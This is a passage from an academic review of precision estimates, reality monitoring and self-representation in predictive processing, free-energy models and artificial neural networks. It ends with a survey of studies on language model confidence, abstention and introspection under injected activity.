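In Dijkstra and Fleming's simulations, imagined and perceived signals have the same variance, so precision could not distinguish them. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and someone vividly imagines a pattern, producing a signal with an average strength of 3. The signal exceeds the threshold about 69% of the time if its precision is 1, and about 98% of the time if its precision is 16. Higher precision therefore makes the person mistake the imagined pattern for a real one more often. A real but faint pattern with an average strength of 2 and the same precision of 16 would exceed the threshold only about 2% of the time.

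A belief can also be precise without any sense of seeing. Gershman borrows the example of someone in a bathroom who is confident that the wallpaper continues behind her head. She doesn't see it there, but she does seem to see the blurry wallpaper at the edge of her vision.

Confidence also seems not to indicate a signal's source, such as whether a person saw something or imagined it. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) report in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that people's confidence ratings did not separate imagined signals from real ones.

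Precision may still be a useful cue to whether a signal comes from perception or imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming note that imagery is probably less precise, because it starts in brain areas whose neurons each respond to a large part of the visual field. But a reliable cue to the source is not necessarily an estimate of the source. Neat handwriting, for example, can suggest that a page is a fair copy rather than a draft, but the neatness is not itself a judgement that the page is a fair copy.

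### Precision as an input to the monitor

A monitor that relies on the signal-to-noise ratio needs precision, because the ratio is s√λ when activity rises by s and the noise has a precision of λ. The state-space model also needs precision, though Fleming held it fixed in his main example. When both features have a precision of 1, the input (2.5, 1.5) raises the probability that something is present from 50% to 75%, but if their precision falls to 0.1, the same input raises it to only about 53%.

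Fleming illustrates the role of precision with someone in a dark room whose eyes are open in one condition and closed in the other. Both times she is told that there may have been a faint flash, and the activity in her early visual areas is identical. With her eyes closed, she can be sure that she didn't see it. Low precision alone doesn't explain her certainty, since it only returns her to the 50% probability she started with. Fleming therefore suggests letting the awareness state affect the expected precision, so that the state represents both whether something could be seen and whether something is seen.

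Precision could also gain a more definite content from being used as an input. In the network with one camera, low precision did not distinguish fog from a faulty chip. Suppose we add a monitor that dismisses surprising readings as internal noise when precision is low. This is correct when the chip is faulty, but in fog the monitor wrongly dismisses real changes in the light. The natural explanation is that low precision misrepresented the signal as noisy, so the precision now has a content about the signal rather than the scene.

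That still doesn't make it a metarepresentation by Shea's criterion, because "this signal is noisy" is about a physical signal, not about what another state represents. The monitor's conclusion, "this signal does not reflect the world", comes much closer to being one, but not all the evidence for a conclusion about a representation has to be about a representation itself.

### First-order objections

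The obvious objection to the state-space model is that "present" may just mean that something is there. A burglar alarm could use the same graph to infer whether anything is in the house and, if so, whether it is a burglar, a guest or a cat, but its conclusion would be about the house. In the example with tilted patterns, "present" is false if the screen is blank, even if the system has a vivid perceptual state and the variable is called "awareness".

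*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* replies that to conclude something is absent because one hasn't seen it, one has to assume that one would have seen it if it were there. The paper considers two ways to do without this self-model. Someone who returns to her café table may see directly that her laptop is gone, or she may rely on what she has learned about how often things are missing. The paper argues that these alternatives fail in some cases and tacitly need a self-model in others.

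The case of the person with closed eyes supports this reply, because "I saw nothing" is true of her even if there was a flash. Unlike the basic version of the state-space model, the version in which awareness affects precision can distinguish "I saw nothing" from "there was no flash". But knowing that one's eyes are closed is knowledge of one's body, so it is only a step towards a metarepresentation.

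Perceptual reality monitoring is harder to interpret as purely first-order. Suppose someone imagines a left-tilted pattern so vividly that she thinks it is real, and a left-tilted pattern happens to be on the screen, too faint to affect her brain. Her belief that there is a pattern is true, but if the discriminator's output means "this signal comes from the world", that output is false, and only a mistake about her own state explains why.

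But the example also shows that the two outputs Michel gives are not opposites, because the signal in it is internally generated and also happens to match the world. Of these two properties, only the match depends on the signal's content. By Shea's criterion, the discriminator's output is clearly a metarepresentation only if it concerns the match.

A deflationist can also deny that the experiments reveal any such output. In the model that fits the imagery results, a signal counts as real if it is strong enough. A threshold can let strong signals affect beliefs without representing where they came from. The participants also had to say whether there was a pattern on the screen, not where a signal came from. A better test would make people's imagery more vivid than some real patterns and reward them for identifying the source. If they could learn to reject strong imagined signals and accept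 weak real ones, strength alone would not explain their judgements.

First-order theorists of consciousness such as Tye and Dretske could also reply that a perception is conscious because the discriminator's acceptance of the signal makes it available to guide belief, whatever the discriminator represents. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, object more generally that a system could monitor reality without being conscious. Even if both objections are right, the monitor could still represent the system's own states.

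### What each mechanism estimates

The table compares the mechanisms on the assumption that each works as its proponents describe. "Reality threshold" refers to the threshold in the model of mixed signals.

| Mechanism | What it estimates | What the estimate is about | Can it be wrong about the system itself? | Same state or separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior precision | How tightly the evidence constrains a belief | The world, in the standard examples | Not clearly | Same state as the belief |
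| Sensory precision | The usual size of prediction errors | The scene or the signal, depending on its use | Yes, if its use ties it to the signal | Separate |
| Reality threshold | Whether a signal is strong enough to count as real | What is on the screen, if anything | Not clearly | Separate |
| Discriminator | Whether a signal reflects the world | Another representation | Yes, as when it accepts imagery as perception | Separate |
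| Basic state-space model | Whether anything is present | The world | No | Separate |
| State-space model with awareness affecting precision | Whether something is seen and could be seen | The system's access to the world | Yes, as when it expects precise input from closed eyes | Separate |

The mechanisms that most plausibly represent the system's own states are separate from the states they assess, so they support a higher-order theory rather than a same-order one. Pointers suggest how a reflexive state could refer to itself, since a location in a computer's memory can store its own address. If the discriminator stored an output at address 102 with the content "102 is reliable", that output would be about itself and could be false. But Michel's discriminator assesses perceptual signals, not its own outputs. To assess those too, it would need evidence of how often its earlier judgements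 had been right.

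## Realist and instrumentalist readings of free-energy models

An astronomer can predict a planet's path by solving equations that the planet does not solve. Similarly, a scientist might predict an animal's behavior by supposing that it holds beliefs and reduces free energy, even if nothing in the animal corresponds to those beliefs. Such an animal need not represent anything, including itself. Asking what a system's precision estimates are about is therefore worthwhile only if the system really has them.

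### Generative models as maps

Realists hold that brains really contain generative models. Gładziejewski (2016), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, defends this view against a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" for almost anything that comes between a stimulus and a response. Some cells in a frog's visual system respond to bugs and make the frog snap its tongue at them, but Ramsey considers these cells only a link in a causal chain. In his view, a state counts as a representation only if it recognisably functions as one.

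Gładziejewski compares generative models to ordinary maps. A map shares some of the structure of its territory, since towns that are close together on the ground are close together on the paper. A traveller can use it to choose a route, consult it when she is away from the territory, and discover that it is wrong when a road ends at a river. Gładziejewski argues that generative models have all these features. Their variables depend on one another much as causes in the world do, and prediction errors reveal their mistakes.

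In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy also defend realism by appeal to shared structure. They measure misrepresentation by D, the term in the free-energy formula for the divergence between a system's current belief and the belief its generative model implies. In the footprint example, D fell to zero once the householder had updated her belief by Bayes' rule. It would be zero even if hoaxers had made the footprint, so D measures error by the system's own standards. A system that reduces free energy does not normally assess itself by calculating D, because it would first need the exact answer that it is trying to approximate.

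Facchin (2021), in *Are generative models structural representations?*, argues that nobody has yet adequately justified the claim that generative models, like maps, represent by sharing structure with their targets. *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* reconstructs the reasoning behind much of the realist literature: perception approximates Bayesian inference, inference requires representations, and generative models are representations because they are models. The second step is doubtful if a system can behave as though it were making inferences without making any.

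### Instrumentalist and enactive readings

Instrumentalists accept free-energy models as tools for describing and predicting behaviour, but deny that their success shows that organisms contain them. Fictionalists similarly treat talk of an organism's beliefs as a useful pretence. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) lists Thomas van Es among those who favour an instrumentalist approach, along with Matteo Colombo, Lee Elkin and Stephan Hartmann. One of their reasons is that most of the evidence for generative models in the brain is merely consistent with such models, and may fit other explanations equally well. Van Es adds that even if an organism did carry out the computations, its states would only covary with the world, which is not enough to make them a model.

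Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Karl Friston propose an enactive reading, on which the generative model is realised in how an organism controls its exchanges with its surroundings, not in an inner map that it consults. Theorists often say that an organism, in this sense, *is* a model of its environment but does not *have* one. A fish's streamlined body, for example, might be a model of water. If this were the only sense in which organisms were or had models, the positive proposal would fail, because a body can fit its surroundings without containing any state that is about another of its states.

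Realists and instrumentalists each accuse the other of confusing models with the systems they describe. Mel Andrews argues that defenders of the free energy principle mistake features of the mathematics for features of organisms. Kirchhoff, Julian Kiverstein and Ian Robertson answer that critics commit a "literalist fallacy" when they infer instrumentalism because the models are not literally true of their targets. Both complaints seem fair. A street map that draws every road at the same width is wrong about the widths, but the roads it shows are still real. One therefore has to ask which parts of a free-energy model correspond to something in a given system.

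### Markov blankets

The dispute is sharpest over Markov blankets, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 as an aid to statistical inference. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else in the model irrelevant to predicting it. In an example that Bruineberg and colleagues adapt from Pearl, a burglar, a cat or a power surge may set off an alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes leads him to phone when it is silent. Anyone who knows whether the alarm rang and how bad John's tinnitus is can ignore the burglar, the cat and the surge when predicting whether he will phone, so the alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of his call.

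Friston and others also use the term "Markov blanket" for the boundary between an organism and its environment. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles interact in a "primordial soup", selected the eight most densely connected ones as internal states, and calculated their Markov blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this treats a feature of the statistical description as a physical part of the system. The blanket's location depended on the modeller's choices, such as counting electrochemical interactions between particles but ignoring the other forces in the simulation.

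They also argue that Markov blankets can put an organism's boundary in the wrong place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons. Because the hammer and the command can both activate these neurons, the hammer belongs to the Markov blanket of the command, even though it is not one of the patient's sense organs.

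In reply to the paper, Kiefer and Hohwy defend realism about the blankets in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Bruineberg and colleagues do not go far enough, because organism-sized blankets would not serve the purposes Friston's followers have for them even if one accepted them. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum instead of a sharp distinction. A scientist can start with a blanket as a mere tool, then make increasingly specific claims about real mechanisms by adding details about how a cell maintains its membrane. This is reasonable, but the scientist would then be relying heavily on the added details to locate the boundary.

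Another reply, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), bears on self-representation because it distinguishes learning by observation from learning by intervention. To learn from the consequences of its own actions, an agent has to represent its boundary and its relation to the world as well as the world itself. For example, a robot that pushes balls to find out how heavy they are has to separate the movements it caused from those that would have happened anyway. If this is right, some agents represent their own boundaries. They do so because of how they learn, not because they have a Markov blanket, since a cell can have a membrane without representing it. Representing a body's boundary is still first-order, because the boundary is not itself a representation.

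### The Watt governor

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, which partly close the steam valve and slow the engine. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that performs a task well without representing anything. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, a computer given the same task would start by measuring the flywheel's speed, whereas the governor has no symbols for speed or anything else.

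Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that one can nevertheless describe the governor as performing active inference. They treat the angle of the arms, ψ, as its sensory input, and suppose that it infers a hidden state x of the engine. Its generative model is

ψ = x + noise,

rate of change of x = −α(x − ψ₀) + noise,

where ψ₀ is the angle at which the engine runs steadily under its current load, and α is how quickly the governor expects x to return to that angle. Baltieri and colleagues make α very large. The governor's estimate of x then goes straight to ψ₀ and stays there whatever the arms do, much as the thermostat's expectation stayed at 20 degrees. Since perception cannot reduce the prediction error, action has to, and the rule for action becomes

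rate of change of action = −c · π · (ψ − ψ₀),

where π is the sensory precision and c is the effect of an action on the angle. The last step is to set c to sin ψ₀ and π to k/I. Here I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, or how strongly it resists changes in speed, and k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. The rule is then identical to the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes when it is close to its steady state.

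Suppose that c is 0.5, the precision is 2, and the arms are 0.1 radians too high. The engine then slows by 0.1 radians per second every second. With a flywheel of twice the inertia, the precision falls to 1 and the engine slows half as quickly. This "precision" is only a measure of how easily the flywheel changes speed. The arms indicate the speed exactly as well as before, and no part of the governor estimates how reliable they are, even though lower precision in the model represents lower confidence in sensory input.

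Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for this generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The noise terms represent a scientist's uncertainty, and the large value of α is the scientist's assumption. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

Whenever the governor corrects the engine's speed, it increases the evidence for the model that Baltieri and colleagues wrote down. On the other description, the engine increases the evidence for a model of the governor. Nothing about the machine favours either description, so what counts as the "self" in "self-evidencing" depends here on who is describing the machine. If a system can be self-evidencing without containing a model, then self-evidencing is not proof that a system represents its model.

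A realist can accept all of this and still hold that brains are different. Seth and colleagues agree that the governor is at most a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, but think it better to say that brains *have* models. They suggest that this claim is justified when it leads to testable predictions that scientists would not have made without it. One could also argue that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, since it varies with the speed and controls the valve, but the governor would still have no representation of its own reliability.

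*Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist calling the governor representational mainly because its parts affect each other by force. But electrical forces also operate a computer's circuits, so force cannot be the whole difference between a governor and a computer. It matters more whether the system has a separate state that plays the role the model describes.

### A precision that a program reads

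Such a state is often easy to find in an engineered predictive coding network. Suppose a program does the calculation from the thermometer example with a sensory precision of 0.25 stored in memory, and estimates the temperature as 2 degrees. If an engineer changes only the stored precision, from 0.25 to 4, the estimate becomes 8 degrees. She could not do this to the governor, because the only way to change its "precision" is to change how the engine itself behaves. Instrumentalism about the program's sensory precision is therefore wrong, at least if it means that the quantity exists only in a scientist's description.

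This does not make every quantity in the mathematics real. The program may have no memory location for its posterior precision, just as Granier and colleagues' network had no unit for it. It need not store its free energy either. A programmer may print the free energy to monitor training, but if the network learns from its local errors, deleting the line of code that prints it will change nothing else. The program can therefore increase the evidence for its model without recording how much evidence there is.

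Wiese (2016), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, similarly argues that a system can perform Bayesian inference without representing probabilities. To combine a Gaussian prior with data, for example, it needs only means, variances and the number of samples.

Wiese also explains why finding a stored number is not enough to determine what it represents. He adopts Frances Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content, which she illustrates with a cash register. When a customer buys an apple and a pear for one euro each, the register enters a state representing 1 twice and then a state representing 2. These numbers are the mathematical contents of its states. The cognitive content of the first 1 is the price of the apple, and that of the second is the price of the pear. Nobody could discover this by examining the addition. Egan thinks that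 scientists ascribe cognitive contents partly to suit their explanatory purposes. Wiese uses her distinction without accepting this view, and sees no reason in principle why cognitive contents could not have a naturalistic basis.

Wiese counts precision estimates among the core mathematical contents of predictive processing. A stored value of 0.25 clearly has such content, because the program multiplies errors by it, but its mathematical content was the same in the fog as with the faulty chip. Engineers can read the number, trace every line of code that uses it, and still disagree about whether it represents a variable scene or a poor signal. A variable name such as `sensor_reliability` would not settle the disagreement, since the program would run identically if they renamed the variable `fog`.

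*Moderate Predictive Processing* proposes that realists and their opponents really disagree about the contents of generative models, not about the functions of the structures involved, and that predictive processing itself does not constrain those contents enough to settle the dispute.

### Testing whether belief variables belong to the system

Brains have no source code in which to look up belief variables, and even in a computer the beliefs of an active inference model may be spread over many numbers. Ma and Kanai therefore ask what would make a belief variable a fact about a system and not just a convenient description. They answer that the belief-level description must track facts about the system's dynamics independently of the modeller's choices.

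Ma and Kanai start from an example in which the same sequence of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or for stock-market prices, depending on how someone labels it. They accept that such labels belong to the observer. But raising one of the voltages may switch a transistor, whatever anyone thinks the voltages stand for. They therefore propose two criteria. A property must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without altering how they affect each other. It must also depend on an organised set of variables that constrain one another, and this organisation must show up in how the system responds to interventions. A recording of a network's activity fails the second criterion, because changing one moment of the recording does not alter what comes next.

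A researcher still has to choose where the system ends, which variables to measure and how to intervene. Ma and Kanai argue that these choices, unlike labels, can be wrong, because they lead to predictions about the effects of interventions, and those predictions may fail. After making these choices, the researcher can compare coarse and fine descriptions using a measure such as effective information, which is how much information the next state gives about the current one when an experimenter sets the current state at random, with every option equally likely.

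Suppose a small network has four patterns of activity. Patterns 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, and pattern 4 always leads to itself. A modeller describes the first three as "low precision" and the fourth as "high precision". At the level of single patterns, the effective information is

2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

At the modeller's level it is 1 bit, because low precision always leads to low precision and high to high. If she had grouped pattern 1 with 2 and pattern 3 with 4, it would have been only about 0.08 bits. The network's behaviour thus supports her original grouping over both alternatives. In a real test, researchers would compare a model's belief variables with finer and coarser descriptions of the same brain or computer, and check whether changing a belief had the effects the model predicts.

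The governor would fail such a test. Its supposed estimate of the engine's state is always ψ₀, and an engineer could not adjust any part to change that estimate without changing ψ₀. The program's stored precision does much better, since changing it has the effect that the mathematics predicts. Ma and Kanai consider the question open for active inference theories of consciousness, including the Beautiful Loop Theory. They also acknowledge that different measures may favour different levels of description, and that the choice between measures depends partly on one's theory of consciousness.

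Even if a precision passed all of these tests, its content would still be in dispute. In the four-pattern network, the effective information would be the same if the modeller had called her two groups "foggy" and "clear", so by the first criterion neither pair of names describes the network's internal organisation. The content may depend on relations to the environment, such as what the network's training rewarded, but Ma and Kanai deliberately leave open whether such relations matter.

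Self-representation has a practical advantage here because the representing state and the state it is supposed to represent belong to the same system, so an experimenter can intervene on both. In the system whose second network predicted the first network's errors, she could make the first network less accurate without changing the noise in its input or the rewards for its answers. If the second network's estimate followed the change, that would be evidence that it tracked the first network's accuracy. If it still predicted the old error rate after many more trials, calling the estimate a belief about the first network would reflect the modeller's interpretation more than the system's properties.

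## Uncertainty and precision in artificial neural networks

Engineers can ask what each estimate of reliability in a network measures, which other parts of the network use it, and whether a mistake in it would be a mistake about the network itself. In most of the largest predictive coding networks, designers fix every precision at 1, so there are no precision estimates to examine in this way.

### Predictive coding networks in 2025 and 2026

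Predictive coding networks stayed small for a long time because their learning signal fades with depth. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) explain in *Error Highways* that the error starts at the output, where the engineer has supplied the correct answer, and moves back one layer at each step of inference. It shrinks along the way because it is multiplied by the step size at each layer. With a step size of 0.1, the first correction to reach a layer six steps from the output is one millionth the size of the original error.

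Several groups have found ways around this. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks, using skip connections that carry activity past some of the layers. Mohammadi and Ororbia reached the same depth without skip connections by sending the output error directly to hidden layers. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) mentions residual networks of 1,000 layers and credits them to the method of *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026). The most demanding task so far is ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of the photographs, compared with 12.2% when they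 trained the network by backpropagation, the usual method.

Kerjan and colleagues' network minimises the sum of its squared errors, which is the energy when every precision is 1. Each layer predicts the next, from the photograph to its label, whereas predictions in Granier and colleagues' network run in the opposite direction. When the trained network classifies a new photograph, its output is not fixed, so each layer takes the value that the previous layer predicts. Every error is then zero, and the network behaves like an ordinary feedforward one. It has no estimate of its reliability and no nonzero errors from which to compute one.

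Some designers do vary the precision, but only to help with training. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with 15 hidden layers in which precision follows a schedule the designers chose to balance the learning signals across layers. This schedule is a setting rather than an estimate of how variable anything is.

### A network that infers its precisions

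In *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) built what they believe is the first deep network that infers its precisions as it runs. The network is made of hierarchical Gaussian filters, which are also used to track volatility in studies of learning. Each unit holds a mean and a precision.

In the simpler version, a unit adds to its own precision a share of the precision of the unit that it predicts. For an active unit,

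new precision = own predicted precision + (weight)² × predicted precision of the other unit.

If these precisions are 1 and 4 and the weight is 0.5, the new precision is 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, whether the prediction was perfect or missed by 10. Baskakovs and colleagues point out that precisions in this version settle at values that depend on the network's structure and not on its accuracy. Posterior precision had the same problem in the linear-Gaussian case, and here it occurs in every hidden layer.

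This version nevertheless performed well at recognising small pictures of clothing. With two hidden layers of 32 units, it was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a standard predictive coding network and 86.3% for one trained by backpropagation. With eight layers of 128 units, the figures were 87.3%, 78.1% and 88.8%. The improvement over standard predictive coding may not be due entirely to precision, because the new network also replaces many small steps of inference with a single exact update.

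In the other version, each hidden unit has a volatility parent, another unit that learns from squared errors and adjusts the precision. Baskakovs and colleagues tested this version on points arranged in four interlocking spirals. In a network with 16 layers, the precisions rose by several orders of magnitude during training, and the network classified the points less accurately than one with fixed precisions.

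The set of spirals didn't change during training, so the rise in precision must have come from changes in the network. This is some reason to think that these precisions concern the network's own fit and not a changing world. But the network uses them only to scale the changes to its beliefs and weights, so they could instead be settings that represent nothing, like a learning rate.

### Networks that output a variance

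An ordinary network can also learn a precision, without any predictive coding. Suppose one forecasts tomorrow's temperature from today's weather map, and has two outputs, a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance, s. If the actual temperature is y, the usual training loss is

½(y − μ)² exp(−s) + ½s.

Here exp(−s) is the precision λ, and s is −log λ. The loss is therefore ½λe² − ½ log λ, exactly the energy of a Gaussian prediction in a predictive coding network. The resemblance extends to how the two networks learn. The slope of the loss with respect to s is

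½(1 − λe²) = λ × ½(1/λ − e²),

which is Granier and colleagues' second-order error multiplied by the precision. Backpropagation therefore computes second-order errors in a network that few people would suspect of representing itself. Anyone who thinks that the same quantity makes a predictive coding network self-representing has to find the difference somewhere else, perhaps in how the network uses it.

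In Granier and colleagues' network, precision changes the estimate that the network settles on, whereas the weather network doesn't use its variance once training is over. Deleting that output wouldn't change the forecast. The variance is still informative to a farmer, just as the teacher's red face was informative to his student. If another program used the variance to decide when to issue a frost warning, the variance would have a role in a larger system, but its content could still be that tomorrow's temperature is hard to predict.

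### What a network has not learned

A weather forecast can be uncertain because the weather is unpredictable or because the network was trained on too little data. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls the first aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. He notes that ordinary networks can't easily distinguish the two. A network that outputs a single variance has this difficulty because, without snowstorms in its training data, it can't learn how wrong its snowstorm forecasts are.

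Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks that they train separately from different random starting weights. Where the data determine the answer, the members should agree, and elsewhere each is free to guess differently. If H is the entropy of a prediction, which measures how undecided it is, then

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction).

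If two networks both give rain a 50% chance, their average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one network gives rain a 99% chance and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.92 bits.

This disagreement is a better candidate for metarepresentation than the variance is. It compares the contents of several predictions, and engineers use it to choose which examples a network should learn from next. If an ensemble selected more records of a certain kind of day and they turned out to be pure noise, the natural explanation would be that it had overestimated how much it had left to learn. Even the plainest description of the state's content, "more records would change the forecast", refers to the forecast. But an ensemble has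 such a state only if it computes the disagreement and acts on it itself, and often an engineer does both instead. When the ensemble does compute the disagreement, the result is a separate state from the predictions it concerns.

Disagreement between networks can also badly understate how much they don't know. Kirsch trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of clothing. When he made the networks 128 times wider, their average disagreement about the clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110, although they still hadn't been trained on any clothing. He suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble of many smaller networks and averages over them, so wide networks make similar predictions even about things none of them has learned. The wide networks' disagreement still distinguished clothing from digits slightly better than the narrow networks' did, so it remained useful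 for ranking inputs.

### An agent whose attention the experimenters adjust

The agent in *Awareness of being*, by Hayato Idei, Keisuke Suzuki and Yuichi Yamashita, faces several kinds of uncertainty. It lives in a simulated square, where it gains energy near food and loses it by moving. The food changes position, and the agent can visit a cue to find out where the food is. It senses its own position, the cue and its energy level, and these senses become noisier when its energy is too low or too high.

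A recurrent network, in which activity at one moment affects activity at the next, learns to predict these senses and how noisy they will be. One module estimates the noise that the agent can expect in its circumstances, and another estimates noise with unexpected causes. These estimates have clearer content than those of the network with one foggy camera, because the designers made the noise depend on the agent's energy rather than on anything like fog. The training history therefore favours the content "my senses are poor", which is about the agent but is first-order content about its body.

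The agent's beliefs at each moment minimise a version of free energy,

F = −log p(x) + W × D(beliefs, prior expectations),

where x is the sensory input and D measures how far the beliefs in all the modules have moved from what the network expected beforehand. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity. For future moments, where there is no input yet, the first term becomes the amount of sensory noise that the agent predicts, so it tends towards futures in which its senses work well. The number W, which the paper calls the meta-prior, sets the balance between the two terms.

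In the earlier example, a prediction of 0 degrees and a good thermometer's reading of 10 gave an estimate of 8. If the precisions stay fixed, multiplying the prediction's weight by W changes the estimate to 40/(4 + W), which is about 9.8 when W is 0.1 and about 2.9 when W is 10. As W increases, the agent relies more on what it already believes and less on its senses.

The experimenters then simulated rest. They held the energy reading at a calm, constant value and removed all errors from the other senses, so any movement the agent predicted was imaginary. With W at 1, the agent mostly tracked its energy and occasionally imagined moving, which the paper calls the "being" mode. With W at 10, its beliefs about its bodily needs sometimes shifted even though its body was calm, and it began to imagine moving around. The paper calls this the "doing" mode and compares it to mind-wandering. Across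 ten trained networks, high values of W significantly reduced the share of time the agent spent at rest in its imagination. Low values produced what the paper calls "deep-being", a model of mindfulness, but the increase in rest over the baseline was not statistically significant.

The paper interprets W as a form of attention to one's own current mode. But the experimenters chose every value of W, from 0.1 to 10, and no variable in the agent represents it. The agent therefore cannot be wrong about W, and changing W does not revise any opinion the agent has of how far to trust itself. At a W of 10, the agent does acquire a false belief, but about its body. In Sandved-Smith and colleagues' model of mind-wandering, by contrast, the agent inferred whether it was focused and could be mistaken.

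The paper suggests that awareness of being aware might need a further level of attention directed at W. The agent would then have to infer W, perhaps from how often it imagined moving while its senses were calm, and could mistakenly infer that it was open to its senses while ignoring them. Because W applies to the beliefs in every module, an estimate of W would resemble a small hyper-model, but it would describe how strongly the agent holds to its beliefs, not whether they are true.

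### Confidence and abstention in language models

Large language models also produce measures of confidence, although most of them are not predictive coding networks. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and engineers can read the probability of the option it chose. They can also ask the model how confident it is, but its stated confidence often differs from that probability.

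Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use such confidence to decide when to abstain, much as Hampton's monkeys could decline a test. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions correctly when it had to choose one of four options. When it could also abstain, it did so 56.6% of the time and was right on 69.1% of the questions it still answered. The probability it had assigned to its answer when it could not abstain predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability, corrected for miscalibration, was about 77%.

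A first-order explanation is possible here, as it was for the monkeys. A 77% probability that Michael Sugeno won a certain award is a claim about the award. A model can abstain when no option is probable enough without representing its own answer as doubtful. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may arise directly from the process of choosing an answer.

They also intervened on the model Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with its activity on questions where the preference was weak, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. It abstained on 66.5% of the questions when they subtracted the most and 7.0% when they added the most. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it attempted many that it would otherwise have skipped.

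This is good evidence that the direction in the model's activity controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers. But they selected the direction partly by how probable abstaining was, so adding it might just make the model less likely to abstain.

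A language model's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later have to commit to the answer or withdraw it. One can score a confidence measure by how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. In four models without extended reasoning, the option probabilities scored between 62% and 80%, and ratings on a verbal scale scored between 53% and 65%. The verbal ratings predicted whether the model would commit to its answer better than whether the answer was right, typically by 13 percentage points. The option probabilities predicted both about equally well.

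Kumaran then statistically removed from the verbal ratings what they shared with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, activity immediately after the answer indicated whether the model would commit, even before the choice was mentioned. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their ratings.

A model that says it is 90% sure is describing its answer as reliable. An internal state with the same content would be a metarepresentation. Kumaran's results suggest that the state behind the model's statement is closer to a readiness to keep its answer. This readiness is a property of the model that guides its behavior, but it may not represent anything, just as a person can be bold without believing that she is usually right. If it is a prediction, it is about the model's own next decision, so it could be correct even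 when the answer is wrong.

### The same text with different activity inside

A hard question changes both the input and the model's processing, so low confidence could be about either. Some recent experiments avoid this ambiguity by changing the model's internal activity while keeping the text the same, much as the faulty chip changed the camera's signal but not the scene.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity, and asked whether they noticed one. To make such a thought, he subtracted a model's activity on ordinary text from its activity on text in capital letters, then added the difference to the model's activity while it read something else. Some models reported and identified an injected thought before it had affected any words from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey warns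 that other details in these reports, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injections made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which is a simpler explanation for its performance on the yes-or-no part of the task. But this bias can't explain how the same model identified which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy, or which of two injections was stronger, with 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in an early layer.

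*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looked for the mechanism in three families of models. It kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere. A small group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) influenced whether the model reported a change. Another group, in a later layer, helped select the position. Deciding whether something has changed and deciding where therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

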